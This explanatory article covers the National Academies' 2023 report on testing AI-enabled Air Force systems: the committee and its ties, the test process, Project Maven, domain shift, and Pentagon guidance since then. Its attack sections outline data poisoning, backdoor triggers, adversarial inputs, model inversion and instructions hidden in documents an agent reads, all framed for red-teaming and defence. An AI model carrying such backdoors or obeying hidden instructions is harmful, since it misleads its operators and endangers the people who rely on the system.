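# The Air Force Studies Board and Its 2023 Report on Testing AI-Enabled Systems

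## The Board, the request and the committee

The National Academies' *Test and Evaluation Challenges in Artificial Intelligence-Enabled Systems* (2023) is a report on how the US Air Force and Space Force test systems that contain artificial intelligence (AI). A committee of outside experts wrote it at the Air Force's request. Their main finding was that the Department of the Air Force, which contains both services, had no standard process for testing AI and could not yet test it as rigorously as it tests aircraft and missiles. The committee concluded that the department would be unable to bring AI into its systems successfully until that changed.

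The report's publisher, the National Academies of Sciences, Engineering, and Medicine, is a private nonprofit that advises the US government under an 1863 congressional charter. Blatt (2023) announced the report for the Academies on September 7, 2023, in *U.S. Department of the Air Force Must Invest in Artificial Intelligence Development*. "Test and evaluation" is the military's name for collecting data on how a system performs and using it to judge whether the system is fit for use.

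### The Air Force Studies Board

The committee worked under the Air Force Studies Board (the Board), which has been the main link between the Air Force and the Academies since 1962. According to the National Academies' *Air Force Studies Board* page, its remit ranges from science and engineering to acquisition (the buying of equipment), logistics and personnel. The Board's formal mission is to give the Department of the Air Force independent outside advice. The department also pays for the Board, which coordinates its work with the Air Force's deputy assistant secretary for science, technology and engineering. The Air Force has a large say in what the reports cover, so the Board's independence depends on who writes and reviews them.

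The Board has covered a broad range of subjects. The National Academies' list of its publications includes a 2021 report on teaching acquisition staff to use data, a 2022 report on the Advanced Battle Management System (the Air Force's project for linking sensors, commanders and weapons), and a 2023 report on whether a ground-based radio network could interfere with GPS. In 2025 the National Academies published a report on the department's digital transformation.

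The National Academies list the Board as active. Its chair is Arnold Bunch, a retired general who once led Air Force Materiel Command, which develops, tests and maintains the service's equipment. Ellen Pawlikowski, who chaired the Board when the AI report came out, had led the same command. The current roster also includes Christopher Azzano, who was already a member in 2023 and is a former commander of the Air Force Test Center, the organization the committee had to examine.

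A consensus study, the Academies' most formal product, starts from a statement of task, which defines what the sponsor is paying to learn. The Academies then appoint a committee of volunteers, who hear evidence, deliberate in private and write the findings, conclusions and recommendations they can agree on. Outside reviewers comment confidentially on the draft, but they do not see the final text or endorse the report. Steve Bellovin of Columbia University and Bob Sproull of the University of Massachusetts Amherst oversaw the review of the AI report and had to make sure that the committee considered every comment. According to the National Academies, the committee and the institution are solely responsible for the content. The published report represents the institution's position on the statement of task.

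Workshop proceedings carry much less weight than a committee's report because they record what individual speakers said, and the Academies endorse none of it. This study produced both, with titles similar enough to confuse readers. The shorter document, the National Academies' *Testing, Evaluating, and Assessing Artificial Intelligence–Enabled Systems Under Operational Conditions* (2023), summarizes talks from the committee's workshop. In one talk, Jane Pinelis, then chief of AI assurance at the Pentagon's Chief Digital and AI Office, argued that testers cannot test for everything and should become more willing to accept risk. That was her own opinion, whereas the whole committee endorsed the finding that the department lacked a standard process for testing AI.

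### The request and how it grew

Air Force Materiel Command and the 96th Test Wing at Eglin Air Force Base requested the study. The wing tests air-delivered weapons, navigation equipment and command systems, and belongs to the Air Force Test Center, which is part of the command. The charge was to examine the Test Center's capacity to test AI "under operational conditions and against realistic threats", so the command and the wing were in effect asking outsiders to review their own organization.

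The National Academies statement of task divides the work into three:

1. Evaluate the testing methods of the Department of the Air Force and contrast them with those of commercial industry.
2. Consider examples of "AI corruption", both under operational conditions and from malicious cyberattacks.
3. Recommend promising areas of research that could help to detect and limit such corruption.

The committee had little AI in service to examine, and its sponsors were asking about a problem they expected to have soon. The Government Accountability Office, the audit agency of the US Congress, had counted 80 Air Force and Space Force projects that included AI as of April 2021. Research and development money paid for 74 of these and procurement money for the other six. The committee knew of no major acquisition program that had taken modern AI beyond prototypes and demonstrations, though it acknowledged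 that classified programs might have. In one typical demonstration, in 2020, an algorithm controlled the sensors and navigation of a U-2 spy plane on a training flight while the pilot flew the plane.

The committee first met in April 2022, when the Test Center's commander, Major General Evan Dertien, spoke for the sponsor. A three-day workshop followed in late June. Between the workshop and December, the committee heard 30 speakers, by a count of the agendas printed with the report. They included technical staff from three Air Force test squadrons, university researchers, two companies that sell AI testing tools, Nicholas Carlini, a research scientist at Google Brain, and an official from the Office of the Director, Operational Test and Evaluation, which oversees operational testing across the Pentagon. Members also visited Eglin, and their evidence sessions continued into early 2023.

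By then the study had gone beyond its three assigned tasks. The committee had meant to keep to them, but it came to think that the sponsor's questions made sense only as part of a larger question about how the department buys AI. May Casterline, one of the two chairs, told Federal News Network that the original questions were "fairly narrow" and that testing turned out to involve many parts of the department.

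Part of the trouble was that the first task called for comparing a single Air Force method with the commercial one, when each project had developed its own tests and set its own standards. The committee acknowledged that this made current methods hard to evaluate.

Testers also depend on decisions that other people make years earlier. A model used in unfamiliar conditions needs retraining on data from those conditions. An aircraft can supply that data only if its sensors record it in a usable form and the aircraft can send it back, so whoever writes the aircraft's requirements has to ask for both capabilities. At the workshop, Chad Bieber, a tester from the Chief Digital and AI Office, said that engineers cannot add measuring instruments to an AI system afterwards, because the addition might change how the software operates. Marshall Kendrick of the 45th Test Squadron said that a squadron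 working for fees needs a contract before it can hire people or build anything, so it can hardly prepare for AI ahead of its customers.

These are good reasons for going beyond the Test Center, and they explain why the committee addressed its main recommendations to the department's leadership. Its argument about culture is weaker. Aircrews trust a newly tested aircraft because of the test community's record over some 70 years, and the committee thought that testers could earn the same trust for AI only if their processes, requirements and habits all changed. The evidence for this, and for the main finding, comes largely from briefings and the visit to Eglin. No one audited a sample of programs. The briefers were mostly describing gaps in their own organizations, which makes them more believable, although an organization that reports a gap may also want money to fill it.

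### The committee and its ties

Fourteen people served on the committee. Trevor Darrell (University of California, Berkeley), Nandi Leslie (Raytheon Technologies) and Humberto Silva (Sandia National Laboratories) left in December 2022, the month when the others were dividing up the writing. Casterline, an image scientist at the chip company NVIDIA, co-chaired the committee with Thomas Longstaff, chief technology officer of the Software Engineering Institute at Carnegie Mellon University. The other nine who stayed included university specialists in computer vision, software engineering, statistics and rescue robotics, a mathematician, a data scientist from Intel and a former chief technology officer of MIT Lincoln Laboratory. Two were retired Air Force generals: Craig Baker, a former test pilot, and Jack Shanahan.

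NVIDIA, Casterline's employer, supplied the report's main commercial example, the company's method for testing the AI in self-driving cars. Two of the 30 speakers came from NVIDIA. At least eight diagrams in the chapter on testing are the company's, including one that shows where the Air Force would have to adapt commercial products to its needs. In the same chapter, the committee urged the department to standardize its computing hardware, partly so that the market would grow large enough to attract commercial vendors. It named graphics processors, NVIDIA's best-known product, as typical hardware for running AI models.

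The advice may still be right. Self-driving cars are a sensible comparison, since they too put AI into a complex machine that can kill people. The committee also said that the Air Force could not use commercial products unmodified. But it examined one company's approach in far more depth than any other, and learned about it largely from that company's staff.

Shanahan's situation is similar. The main military example is Project Maven, which the Pentagon set up in 2017 to pick out objects in drone video with commercially developed algorithms. Shanahan established and led it, then became the first director of the Joint AI Center, where a new testing directorate built on Maven's methods. The committee disclosed in a footnote to the case study that Shanahan was a member, and his biography in an appendix gives his role in Maven. The case study is therefore partly an insider's account, and it ends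 with an episode in which Maven's testers rightly held back a vendor's faulty update.

Other ties were looser. According to the biographies in the National Academies report, Robert Bond managed MIT Lincoln Laboratory's part in the Air Force's AI research program with MIT, and Rebecca Willett of the University of Chicago helped to direct a university center of the Air Force Research Laboratory. The committee described the MIT program at length and with approval. One of the workshop speakers worked at Longstaff's institute. Most people who know military AI well have worked on it for the military, so a committee with no such ties would probably have known much less about it.

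Section 15 of the Federal Advisory Committee Act requires the Academies to try to keep anyone with a relevant conflict of interest off a committee of this kind, unless they judge the conflict unavoidable and disclose it publicly. The committee spent almost three hours of its first two meeting days discussing bias and conflicts of interest, and the report also went through outside review. However, the discussions took place in closed session and the reviewers' comments are confidential, so outsiders cannot tell whether anyone questioned the weight that the report gives to NVIDIA or to Maven.

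### The traditional test sequence and three kinds of AI

The committee judged AI testing against a sequence that the Air Force has used for aircraft and weapons since the 1950s. Before testing starts, the program office writes a master plan that sets out the results the system must achieve and the points at which officials will decide whether to continue. Developmental testing comes first, alongside the design work. Engineers check components, then hardware and software together, until they know that the system is safe and meets the contract's technical specification. In operational testing, people like the eventual users operate the system under conditions as close to combat as testers can arrange, to find out whether it can do its mission. For aircraft, the two phases do not overlap. A system that fails operational testing goes back to developmental testing, and one that passes goes to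 the field. When an ordinary unit can use the system effectively, the Air Force declares "initial operating capability". "Full operational capability", which marks the end of testing and development, often comes several years later.

The National Academies report distinguishes three ways AI can enter such a system. An *element* is a single component that uses an AI technique, such as a route planner, and the user does little more than accept or reject its output. An *independent system* combines one or more elements with other parts, such as a user interface, to handle a well-defined problem. Project Maven is one of the committee's examples. In a *joint cognitive system*, people and machines work together on something neither could do alone, passing authority back and forth. The example is a pilot together with an aircraft that contains several AI elements.

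Testing generally gets harder from the first kind to the third. Testers can examine an element in isolation, but in a joint cognitive system the human is one of the parts under test. The committee also warned that if designers give an independent system a chatbot interface, users may wrongly expect it to cooperate with them as a joint cognitive system would.

The scheme sorts AI by its place in a larger system, but a tester also needs to know how the AI works. A route planner and a neural network that detects targets are both elements. The committee noted that the planner's correctness is straightforward to prove, but the network has a very different structure and different weaknesses. The committee also did not always specify which of the three kinds it meant and relied on readers to infer it from context. It treated machine learning and large language models as prominent examples rather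 than the whole subject, and it excluded artificial general intelligence, meaning a system with something like the full range of human abilities.

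## Why the usual test sequence does not fit AI

### A model that passes every test

The committee argued against the existing sequence with a thought experiment. A contractor delivers an AI model for an aircraft, and almost everything has gone well. The model fits the aircraft, the developers have all the labeled data they need, and the requirements are reasonable. Developmental testers have the equipment to check the model against its specification. Operational testers can test it repeatedly and retrain it or ask the contractor to. The model passes both phases, and an ordinary unit takes it over.

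The National Academies report concludes that the process breaks down at that point. Maintaining a model means monitoring it, retraining it and certifying it again. The unit has no staff trained for this, no equipment for it and no instruction to do it.

The generous assumptions strengthen the argument, because the process fails even though the testers have done everything right. The thought experiment shows that somebody must monitor and update the model once it is in service, and under the existing process nobody did. This need not be the unit itself. A central team could do it for many units, provided it got data back from the field.

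An AI model needs testing for as long as it is in service because it works reliably only while the world resembles its training data. The National Academies report describes a cycle of training, use and retraining. Developers frame a problem, prepare data and train a model on it. The model then does its task on new data while people monitor the results. If its performance departs from what they expected, they retrain it on the new observations. Testers have to evaluate each retrained version before anyone installs it.

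In such a cycle, developmental and operational testing merge. Suppose operational testers find that a model misses vehicles in snow. Retraining it with pictures of snow added to the data produces a different model, which needs developmental testing again. This includes regression testing, which checks whether the new model can still do what the old one could. Developmental testers need realistic data from the start, since a good score on unrealistic data is little evidence of how well a model works. The cycle also has no equivalent of full operational capability, the milestone at which aircraft testing ends.

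The committee recorded the missing boundary as Finding 3-4. Better rules could not restore it, but they could set out how testers should work without it. In Recommendation 3-2, the committee asked the department's leaders to prioritize AI testing and make it continuous from design until a system leaves service.

The committee was less clear about whether models in the field change by themselves. The summary of the National Academies report says that one of the main differences from traditional testing is that AI systems can keep learning, and so keep changing, after they are fielded. Chapter 4 says nearly the opposite: "Most current AI models do not learn by themselves in the field." Developers train and test them beforehand, and may retrain them later.

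Testers can examine each version of a frozen model before its release, but a model that updates itself changes too often to certify. Chapter 4 fits the committee's main example, Project Maven, better than the summary does, because Maven received its models in successive versions. Frozen models still need continuous testing because their surroundings change, but this means monitoring them and retesting each new version, which is much more manageable than the task the summary suggests.

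Chapter 4 also qualifies the summary's description of AI as probabilistic. A neural network with fixed weights always gives the same output for the same input. The randomness comes from noisy sensors, missing data and changing surroundings, and the committee worried that there was no good theory for predicting how a model will respond to them.

### Data, domain shift and distant bases

Since a model gets its behavior from data, testers have to examine the data too. The National Academies report calls a dataset *sound* if each sample is a legitimate example of what the model could receive, and *complete* if the samples cover the whole range of possible inputs. Ten thousand clear, correctly labeled photographs of trucks in the desert would be a sound dataset, but an incomplete one for a model that will also be used over forests.

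Completeness is much harder to achieve than the other requirement. Rare events are difficult to record, and developers cannot collect data on situations that have not happened yet. In its account of the car industry, the committee used a narrower standard, under which a dataset is complete once developers have identified every sample that can affect safety. This is more practical, but developers still have to know in advance what might be dangerous.

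*Domain shift* occurs when a model is used in conditions that differ from those it was trained on. The National Academies report gives a mild example from MIT Lincoln Laboratory, which had a model that combined lightning data, satellite images and weather forecasts into radar-like maps for places without radar. The model was developed from work for the Federal Aviation Administration, and engineers had to adjust and retrain it for different regions before the Air Force could use it worldwide. They knew about the shift beforehand and had the data to deal with it. In combat, a wrong answer may be the first sign of a shift, and the committee treated it as certain that models would be used in conditions missing from their training data.

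Simulated data can fill some of the gaps. Developers can alter existing images, insert computer-generated objects into real recordings, or simulate everything that the sensors would pick up. For self-driving cars, NVIDIA combines these methods with tests on tracks and public roads. Replaying a recording gives a model real sensor data, but the recorded traffic cannot react when the car brakes. A full simulation lets traffic react but is somewhat less realistic. Developers can fill only the gaps they have noticed, and the committee acknowledged that finding them is very hard.

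Retraining also requires a way to get data back from the field. Many commercial retraining tools are designed for a constant, fast connection, often to a commercial cloud service. The Air Force cannot guarantee one in most of its operating environments, especially in a crisis, when conditions are also likely to change fastest. The committee knew of no off-the-shelf product that solved the problem (Finding 3-1). It suggested putting computers and trained people at forward bases, where they could retrain and retest models and later send the updates to a central system. This would create more work for testers, because bases that retrain the same model separately will soon have different models, each of which needs its own test.

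### Project Maven

Project Maven is the committee's best evidence that the Pentagon can test AI well. The team's first members had no experience testing AI and found no Pentagon handbook to follow. According to the National Academies report, they relied on the Johns Hopkins University Applied Physics Laboratory, military research laboratories and companies that had already deployed models.

Vendors supplied their own test results, but Maven also tested their models on images the vendors had never seen. A developer who knows the test images can tune a model to them, deliberately or not, and the score will then overstate how well the model handles new images.

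The team's measures included precision and recall. *Precision* is the share of a model's identifications that are correct. *Recall* is the share of the objects present that the model finds. If a video shows 100 trucks and a model marks 80 objects as trucks, 60 of them correctly, its precision is 60/80, or 75 percent, and its recall is 60/100, or 60 percent. Setting the model to mark more objects usually raises recall and lowers precision.

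The mission determines which of the two matters more. The Department of Defense's *Developmental Test and Evaluation of Artificial Intelligence-Enabled Systems Guidebook* (2025) gives the example of a chemical weapons detector. If the contract rewards only detecting attacks, training will increase false alarms, perhaps until the detector is useless. CNAS (2025), a Washington think tank, also warned that technical measures may not track performance in operations. Maven had no formal performance requirements to settle such questions. Its staff translated the scores into terms that users understood, tested the models in a laboratory and in flight, and then decided with the users whether a model did well enough compared with the existing way of working.

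The committee singled out an episode from 2019 and 2020. Every earlier update to a computer vision model had brought an improvement, but a new version scored worse than the one already in service. Testing with more data gave the same result. Users needed the update immediately, and the team could have assumed that its tests were at fault and released the model, but it held the model back until someone could explain the scores. It then discovered that the vendor had lost several key data scientists over a few months and that their replacements, who knew the model less well, had delivered a version without testing it enough. After further work and retesting, the improved model went into service.

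The committee concluded from this case that the government needs its own testers or disinterested outside ones. The case supports this well, but it is one anecdote, without published scores, from a project that a committee member had led. It is also little evidence about domain shift, because the problem came from the vendor's staffing and an ordinary comparison between two versions exposed it.

### The comparison with industry and the arbiter design

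The committee compared the department with companies that already run AI in large, safety-critical products. According to the National Academies report, these companies break requirements into pieces small enough to test and treat model development as a manufacturing process. Their cars and simulators constantly supply new data, and some cars record selectively, when the AI and the driver disagree. The department had invested in making data easier to find, but had little discipline in building and tracking datasets. It also wrote requirements without considering how to test them.

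The comparison with industry has limits, because car companies can collect data every day on the roads where their customers will drive, whereas an air force in peacetime cannot collect data from its next war. Industry's own tools were also limited. One developer's work for Maven had cut the time needed to evaluate a model from months to hours, but the tools that vendors showed the committee mostly measured the accuracy of computer vision models in isolation, and did not yet cover what happens when a model becomes part of a larger system. The committee thought the department was no further behind than most of the government.

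NVIDIA's approach to that larger problem starts from the assertions that AI will always have some way of failing and that no known formal method can demonstrate that it is correct. The 2025 guidebook gives a slightly more positive account of formal methods, since they can sometimes put a limit on a trained model's worst errors. NVIDIA therefore arranges the system so that one failure does less harm. Adding a second neural network may not achieve this, because both networks can fail for the same reason and no known technique measures how often they will. NVIDIA instead pairs a neural network with conventional software that follows written rules, and an arbiter selects which output to use based on the risk. If the network and the software each fail at a rate of 10⁻ⁿ, the pair should fail at a rate of 10⁻²ⁿ.

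Suppose each part fails once in 1,000 cases. If the failures are independent, both parts fail together in 1/1,000 × 1/1,000 of cases, or once in a million. But if a tenth of each part's failures share a cause, such as dirt on a camera that both parts use, the shared failures alone occur once in 10,000 cases. The remaining failures, nine in 10,000 for each part, coincide less than once in a million cases. Both parts therefore fail together about once in 10,000 cases, a hundred times as often as they would if all failures were independent.

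Independence also determines how much testing the design saves. To show with 95 percent confidence that a system fails less than once in a million cases, testers need about three million representative trials without a failure, compared with about 3,000 for a rate of one in 1,000. With two independent parts, testers could run thousands of trials instead of millions, but only if they could establish the independence in some other way. The committee noted that the parts must be diverse and sufficiently free from shared causes of failure for the calculation to hold, but it did not explain how a tester would confirm either condition.

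The arithmetic also assumes that the arbiter never errs. In the example, exactly one part fails in about two of every 1,000 cases. An arbiter that chose wrongly in 1 percent of those would by itself add a failure every 50,000 cases. The Department of Defense guidebook describes a similar design, called "runtime assurance", in which a monitor switches from a capable but unreliable model to a weaker, more dependable one. The design makes the system safer but adds to the testing, because testers must also check that the monitor detects problems in time, that the switch works and that the backup can do the mission.

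### How much testing is enough

The committee treated this as a fundamental question and gave no number. It said the answer depends on urgency, the risks of acting and of waiting, how much a new version differs from the old one, and how much risk users will accept. The committee wanted a senior AI testing official to take up the question as one of the first priorities.

Aircraft testers try a range of speeds and altitudes and estimate how the aircraft behaves in between. This works because behavior mostly changes smoothly and testers can use physics to predict the exceptions. The Department of Defense guidebook warns that a machine-learning model may fail abruptly between two tested points, and that testers have nothing comparable to physics for predicting where. Counting tests is therefore not enough to evaluate a model. The guidebook recommends measuring average and worst-case performance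 separately and actively searching for inputs that make the model fail.

The committee wanted much stricter testing for systems critical to safety or to a mission than for others. For critical systems, especially those that can kill or lead directly to killing, it agreed with the operational test office that every substantive update should go through a short operational test before release. Testers could run this "mini-OT" partly in simulation, using people who knew the original model. The National Academies report does not define "substantive". The committee expected larger changes to need more testing and later updates generally to need less. Maven's bad update came after a run of successful ones, which fits that expectation poorly. Retraining can also alter a model in ways nobody intended, so the size of a change is an unreliable guide to its effects.

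The committee urged leaders to "field to learn", that is, to give users a system after rigorous bench testing and improve it from their feedback. But it also recommended erring on the side of caution until the department had more experience. The department can follow both recommendations by fielding to learn with a tool that sorts maintenance records and being cautious with a weapon. The recommendations conflict when a critical system is urgently needed and only partly understood. One speaker expected some systems to perform so well that leaders would have to field them without full trust or a full explanation, and the committee offered no rule for that case.

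For such decisions the committee recommended the risk management framework of the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), a US standards agency. The framework has four functions: *govern* (build a culture of managing risk), *map* (identify risks in their context), *measure* (assess and track them) and *manage* (set priorities and act). It can ensure that someone asks who may accept a risk and who is accountable for a failure, but it does not specify what failure rate is acceptable. The committee listed the major risk factors as domain shift, deliberate attack, bias, loss of privacy and lack of explainability, and asked the department to develop standard test protocols for them (Recommendation 3-5).

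### Guidance since 2023

When the committee published its report, the operational test office had not issued formal Pentagon-wide guidance on testing AI (Finding 3-3). One of the office's officials admitted that its established test designs were insufficient for AI and that it had no proven replacement.

In Recommendation 3-3, the committee asked the department to follow the progress of ISO/IEC TR 5469, a draft international document on the use of AI in safety functions, and to use it as a starting point. ISO and IEC published the document in January 2024. It describes properties of AI, risk factors and safety methods, but as a technical report it imposes no requirements.

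The operational test office closed much of the gap on December 9, 2024, with the Department of Defense's *DoD Manual 5000.101* (2024). The manual makes Maven's use of withheld data a general rule by requiring testers to keep an independent dataset that shares no items with the developers' data and includes unfamiliar conditions. Each test plan must state when, how and how often developers train the model, so programs must now make clear whether their models are frozen. Testing continues after fielding. Test organizations must make it possible to detect changes in the incoming data promptly and must support returning to an earlier version if a model does not work as it should.

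This directly answers Finding 3-3 but has two weaknesses. The program manager sets the criteria that trigger new operational tests after fielding, which is looser than the committee's standard of testing before every substantive update of a critical system. The manual also assigns the program manager to plan for the model's upkeep and gives no task to the operational unit in the thought experiment.

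The manual's other weakness is that it concentrates on supervised learning, in which a model learns from labeled examples. As issued, it excludes generative AI and reinforcement learning, in which a model learns by trial and error. Yet reinforcement learning produced one of the military's best-known AI results, a 5–0 win over an experienced F-16 pilot in simulated dogfights in 2020. The Air Force's planned uncrewed combat aircraft draw partly on that work, according to the National Academies report.

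A different Pentagon office then published the developmental testing guidebook in February 2025. It addresses Finding 3-4 by recommending a "continuum" of testing instead of a series of separate events, with testers involved from the earliest design work. It calls for data checks similar to the committee's, on whether the data are correct, are labeled correctly, and cover the intended mission. It excludes AI that only follows rules written by people, on the ground that ordinary software testing is adequate for it. It defers fuller treatment of generative AI and reinforcement learning to later editions.

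The guidebook is advisory. CSIAC (2025), a Pentagon-sponsored information center, explained in a briefing on the Pentagon's test policy that instructions and manuals set out what programs must do, while guidebooks explain how to do it. The briefing still listed the instruction on developmental testing as a future document. Operational testing therefore had binding rules for AI before developmental testing did, even though the process is supposed to be continuous.

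In September 2025 the Department of Defense (2025) added a companion guidebook on the developmental testing of autonomous systems, which may or may not use AI. In March 2026 the Pentagon, by then also calling itself the Department of War, issued a manual on cyber developmental testing, as Jamison reported in *War Department Issues Cyber Developmental Test & Evaluation Manual* (2026). The manual addresses cybersecurity, only one of the risks the committee wanted AI testers to cover.

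## Testing against attack and testing with human users

The committee wanted the Air Force to test AI-enabled systems with red teams that play the enemy and in trials with the systems' eventual users. In war, an enemy will look for inputs that a model gets wrong, and a tired operator may accept the model's mistakes or ignore its correct warnings. A good score on a test set doesn't rule out either problem, because the images are fixed and nobody has to act on the model's answers.

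### How an enemy can corrupt a model

The sponsors had asked about "AI corruption", a term with no standard definition. The National Academies report defined it as any manipulation of a system's data, hardware or software, deliberate or not, that causes missing or wrong results, disables the system or exposes hidden information. This covers both fog that distorts a camera's picture and a hacker who breaks into the server. But accidents and attacks need different tests. Trials in a representative sample of weather can show how often fog will cause errors. An enemy picks the conditions in which the model does worst, so the model's average performance is a poor guide to how it will do under attack.

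An enemy can *poison* the training data so that the model learns something false, or present a deceptive input, such as camouflage. In a well-known experiment, researchers altered stop signs so that an image classifier took them for speed limit signs. An *inversion* attack uses a model's answers to reconstruct its training data. An enemy can also mount an ordinary cyberattack, which the committee often considered the larger danger. An intruder who controls the computers can change the output without fooling the model.

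A test on withheld data will reveal poisoning that makes a model less accurate in general. It will usually miss a *backdoor*, which an attacker creates by poisoning the training data so that the model behaves normally until it encounters a trigger, such as a particular marking. Testers cannot try every possible trigger, so the committee proposed testing a safeguard instead. Engineers would add a monitor that detects falling performance, and testers would make the model fail with a simulated backdoor to check that the monitor worked. The committee suggested this for attacks that degrade a model's overall performance. The monitor would probably miss a trigger that hid one type of vehicle, because overall performance would barely change.

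### Whether published attacks would work in war

In Finding 5-1, the committee plays down much of the research on these attacks because researchers assume unimpeded access to the model, which an enemy is unlikely to get when a deployed Air Force system has its normal protections. An attacker with access can calculate which small change to an input will mislead the model. Otherwise the attacker has to guess or experiment, and an enemy cannot send queries to a model on board an aircraft.

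The finding is too sweeping, even on the committee's own evidence. Later in the same chapter, the committee wrote that inversion and manipulation of the surroundings need no direct access, and that attacks can transfer, meaning that an input that fools one model may fool another. An enemy could then develop an attack on its own model and use it against one it had never seen. The finding also depends on the protections holding, yet the committee called break-ins the first and most important risk and said testers could not check for every possible breach.

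Finding 5-1 is compatible with Recommendation 4-4, which asks the department to set up permanent AI red-teaming, if the finding is about academic research and not about the danger as a whole. Otherwise the two are hard to reconcile, because a red team would have little to do if the attacks were impractical. The committee wanted to separate attacks that a major power could carry out from those that work only in a laboratory, and a red team is a sensible way to do that. The committee proposed one scenario in which the enemy breaks into the network and another in which the enemy stays outside and relies on camouflage, concealment and denial. Network protections do nothing against camouflage, so a program manager who read only Finding 5-1 might wrongly leave camouflage out of the tests.

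Others had already called for such a team. Defense One (2021) reported that Rena DeHenre, an Air Force officer, wanted experienced operators to attack the service's algorithms as an adversary would, and argued that the team had to come from the military's own ranks. DeHenre had earlier asked which Air Force organization could help defend its algorithms, and a colleague replied that none existed.

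According to the National Academies report, red teams should be independent but belong to the testing enterprise, and should assume that an enemy will attack at every stage of a system's life. They would imitate the abilities of a major power and help develop attacks on enemy AI. Testers would then test each system against the threats the red team had found. The committee compared this to "red air", the pilots who play the enemy in exercises. A red team can prove that an attack works, but its failure to find one is only weak evidence that a system is safe. The result depends on the team's skill, time and access, so programs would need to report those too.

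SABER, a Pentagon research program on the robustness of battlefield AI, has since taken up the same problem. *SABER: Securing Artificial Intelligence for Battlefield Effective Robustness* (2025), a program description reposted by the Lifeboat Foundation, notes that researchers have known since 2014 how to manipulate AI through its inputs, but typically test attacks in much more controlled settings than a battlefield. This supports the committee's doubts about laboratory research. However, the description gives the reason for the program rather than its results, so it does not show how well the attacks would work in the field.

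### Defenses and their costs

In *adversarial training*, a common defense, developers attack their own model, add the inputs that fooled it to the training data with the correct labels, and retrain it. The committee warned in Finding 5-2 that such defenses are designed for known attacks and fail against new ones. They also often reduce ordinary performance, and nobody understands this trade-off well even on benchmark datasets, which represent war poorly.

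Hardening a detector against attack can make it less accurate in normal use. Suppose a detector finds 95 of every 100 vehicles in normal use and 40 under attack, while a hardened version finds 88 and 70. The hardened version finds more vehicles overall only if attacks affect more than about 19 percent of cases. Choosing between the two versions therefore requires estimating how often an enemy will attack, and an enemy who learns that a detector is easy to fool will attack it more often. In Recommendation 5-1, the committee asked the department to fund research on this trade-off under operational conditions, including ways for people to step in and keep a system working during an attack.

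The committee also saw promise in *certifiable robustness*, a mathematical guarantee that no change of a specified kind can alter a model's answer. It cited work on image classifiers that achieved this for changes within a limited patch of the picture, with little loss of accuracy. A camouflage net over a whole vehicle might fall outside that guarantee.

The committee had weaker evidence for its argument that guardrails, which keep a system's behavior within set limits, can make language models less accurate. It cited OpenAI's calibration curves for GPT-4 with and without guardrails. These curves compare the model's confidence in its answers with how often they are right. They show that GPT-4's confidence was a poorer guide to its accuracy with guardrails, which matters to anyone deciding whether to rely on it, but they do not show that it gave more wrong answers.

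To protect against cyberattack, the committee recommended *zero trust* (Recommendation 5-2). Under this approach, every user, device and program must keep proving its identity even inside the network, gets access only to what it needs, and works in a separate segment so that a break-in cannot spread. The Pentagon was applying its zero-trust strategy only to its enterprise systems, and the committee wanted it extended to every AI-enabled system in the department.

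The committee's claim that zero trust covers "much, if not all" of the ways to attack an AI system is too optimistic. Zero trust can establish that a picture came from the right camera and was not altered in transit, but the picture may still show a decoy. Zero trust also conflicts with rapid retraining, because separating training data from operational networks makes poisoning harder but slows the flow of new data from the field. The committee acknowledged this conflict and conceded that zero trust may not extend to public training data.

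### The research agenda and language models since 2023

The committee's third task concerned research against corruption, and it named six areas in Recommendation 6-1 of the National Academies report: trustworthy AI, foundation models, informed machine learning, AI-based data generators, game-playing AI and the theory of AI.

*Informed machine learning* builds existing knowledge, such as the laws of physics, into a model. This can reduce the range of cases that testers need to cover, provided that the knowledge still applies in use. For example, a model built around one radar may do badly with another. Data generators can produce test cases that would be expensive to collect, but the generators need testing too, because they tend to produce typical examples and testers often need rare ones.

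Work on trustworthy AI includes measuring a model's uncertainty. *Conformal inference*, which the committee thought promising for testing, uses known examples to turn a model's single answer into a set of answers that contains the right one at a chosen rate, such as 90 percent. A large set indicates that the model is unsure. But the standard guarantee requires new data to resemble the known examples, so it can fail under domain shift, when users most need to know that the model is unsure.

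*Foundation models*, of which large language models are the best known, are very large models that developers train once on broad data and then adapt to many tasks. They learn by predicting hidden parts of the data, so nobody has to label the examples. The committee listed them among the remedies for corruption, but its discussion mostly describes new ways for corruption to happen. If several Air Force systems share one base model, they may share its weaknesses. When an adapted model fails, testers may not be able to tell whether the fault lies in the base, the adaptation or the combination. An enemy could also post doctored pictures of jets online for a commercial developer to collect as training data. The committee considered such poisoning almost impossible to detect, and it requires no access to an Air Force network.

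This part of the report has become outdated fastest. In 2023, the committee saw translation, speaker identification and summaries of intelligence as likely early uses of foundation models, and it said models that combine text with other kinds of data were only just becoming available (Finding 6-3). Such models are now ordinary commercial products. The Air Force's plans for AI have also broadened. *How the Air Force Is Deploying AI* (Collins, 2026) lists battle management, cyber defense and predictive maintenance among the service's uses of AI. The Air Force is also preparing for agents, AI systems that carry out tasks in several steps. *Will airmen trust AI?* (Tucker, 2026) reports that making leaders and operators comfortable with agents would require new doctrine, training and permissions.

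Agents change what testers have to look for. In Finding 6-2, the committee noted that no metrics existed for how "hallucination", output that is nonsensical or does not fit the input, affects the tasks people use these models for. A reader may catch such an error in a summary drafted by a model, but an agent may act on it before anyone notices. An enemy can also hide instructions in a document that an agent reads. The committee's chapter on attacks does not discuss this threat, but its general advice to presume attack at every stage still applies.

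Critics have since questioned whether such models belong in critical military systems. The New Lines Institute (2026) argued that benchmark scores have risen without matching gains in real-world reliability, and that even the most capable models are not safe to use unsupervised where failure would cause harm. *Safety Co-Option and Compromised National Security* (2025) also argues that AI developers have replaced established safety methods with vaguer ones, and that foundation models must meet the same risk thresholds as other defense systems. The committee was more permissive about minor uses, accepting that a recommendation tool can tolerate more errors than an autonomous control system. For critical systems, it demanded much stricter testing, which is close to what these critics want.

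### Measuring people and AI together

Even a robust model can fail when people use it. The committee found that the department had no standard, repeatable process for measuring how well people and a system work together (Finding 2-1). In Recommendation 2-1, it asked leaders to prioritize *human-systems integration*, which means designing and testing a system together with the people who will use it. The Air Force had done this before, when it designed aircraft around their crews after poor cockpit design had limited performance in the Vietnam War.

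Engineers rate a technology's maturity on a scale of *technology readiness levels*, from 1, when its basic principles have been observed, to 9, when the system has been proven in operation. The National Academies report recommends also using *human readiness levels*, which rate how ready a system is for the people who will operate it. A target detector could score high on the first scale even if nobody had checked whether operators understood its warnings. In older systems, people made up for such gaps with extra effort, but the committee expected this to work less well with AI that needs constant interaction.

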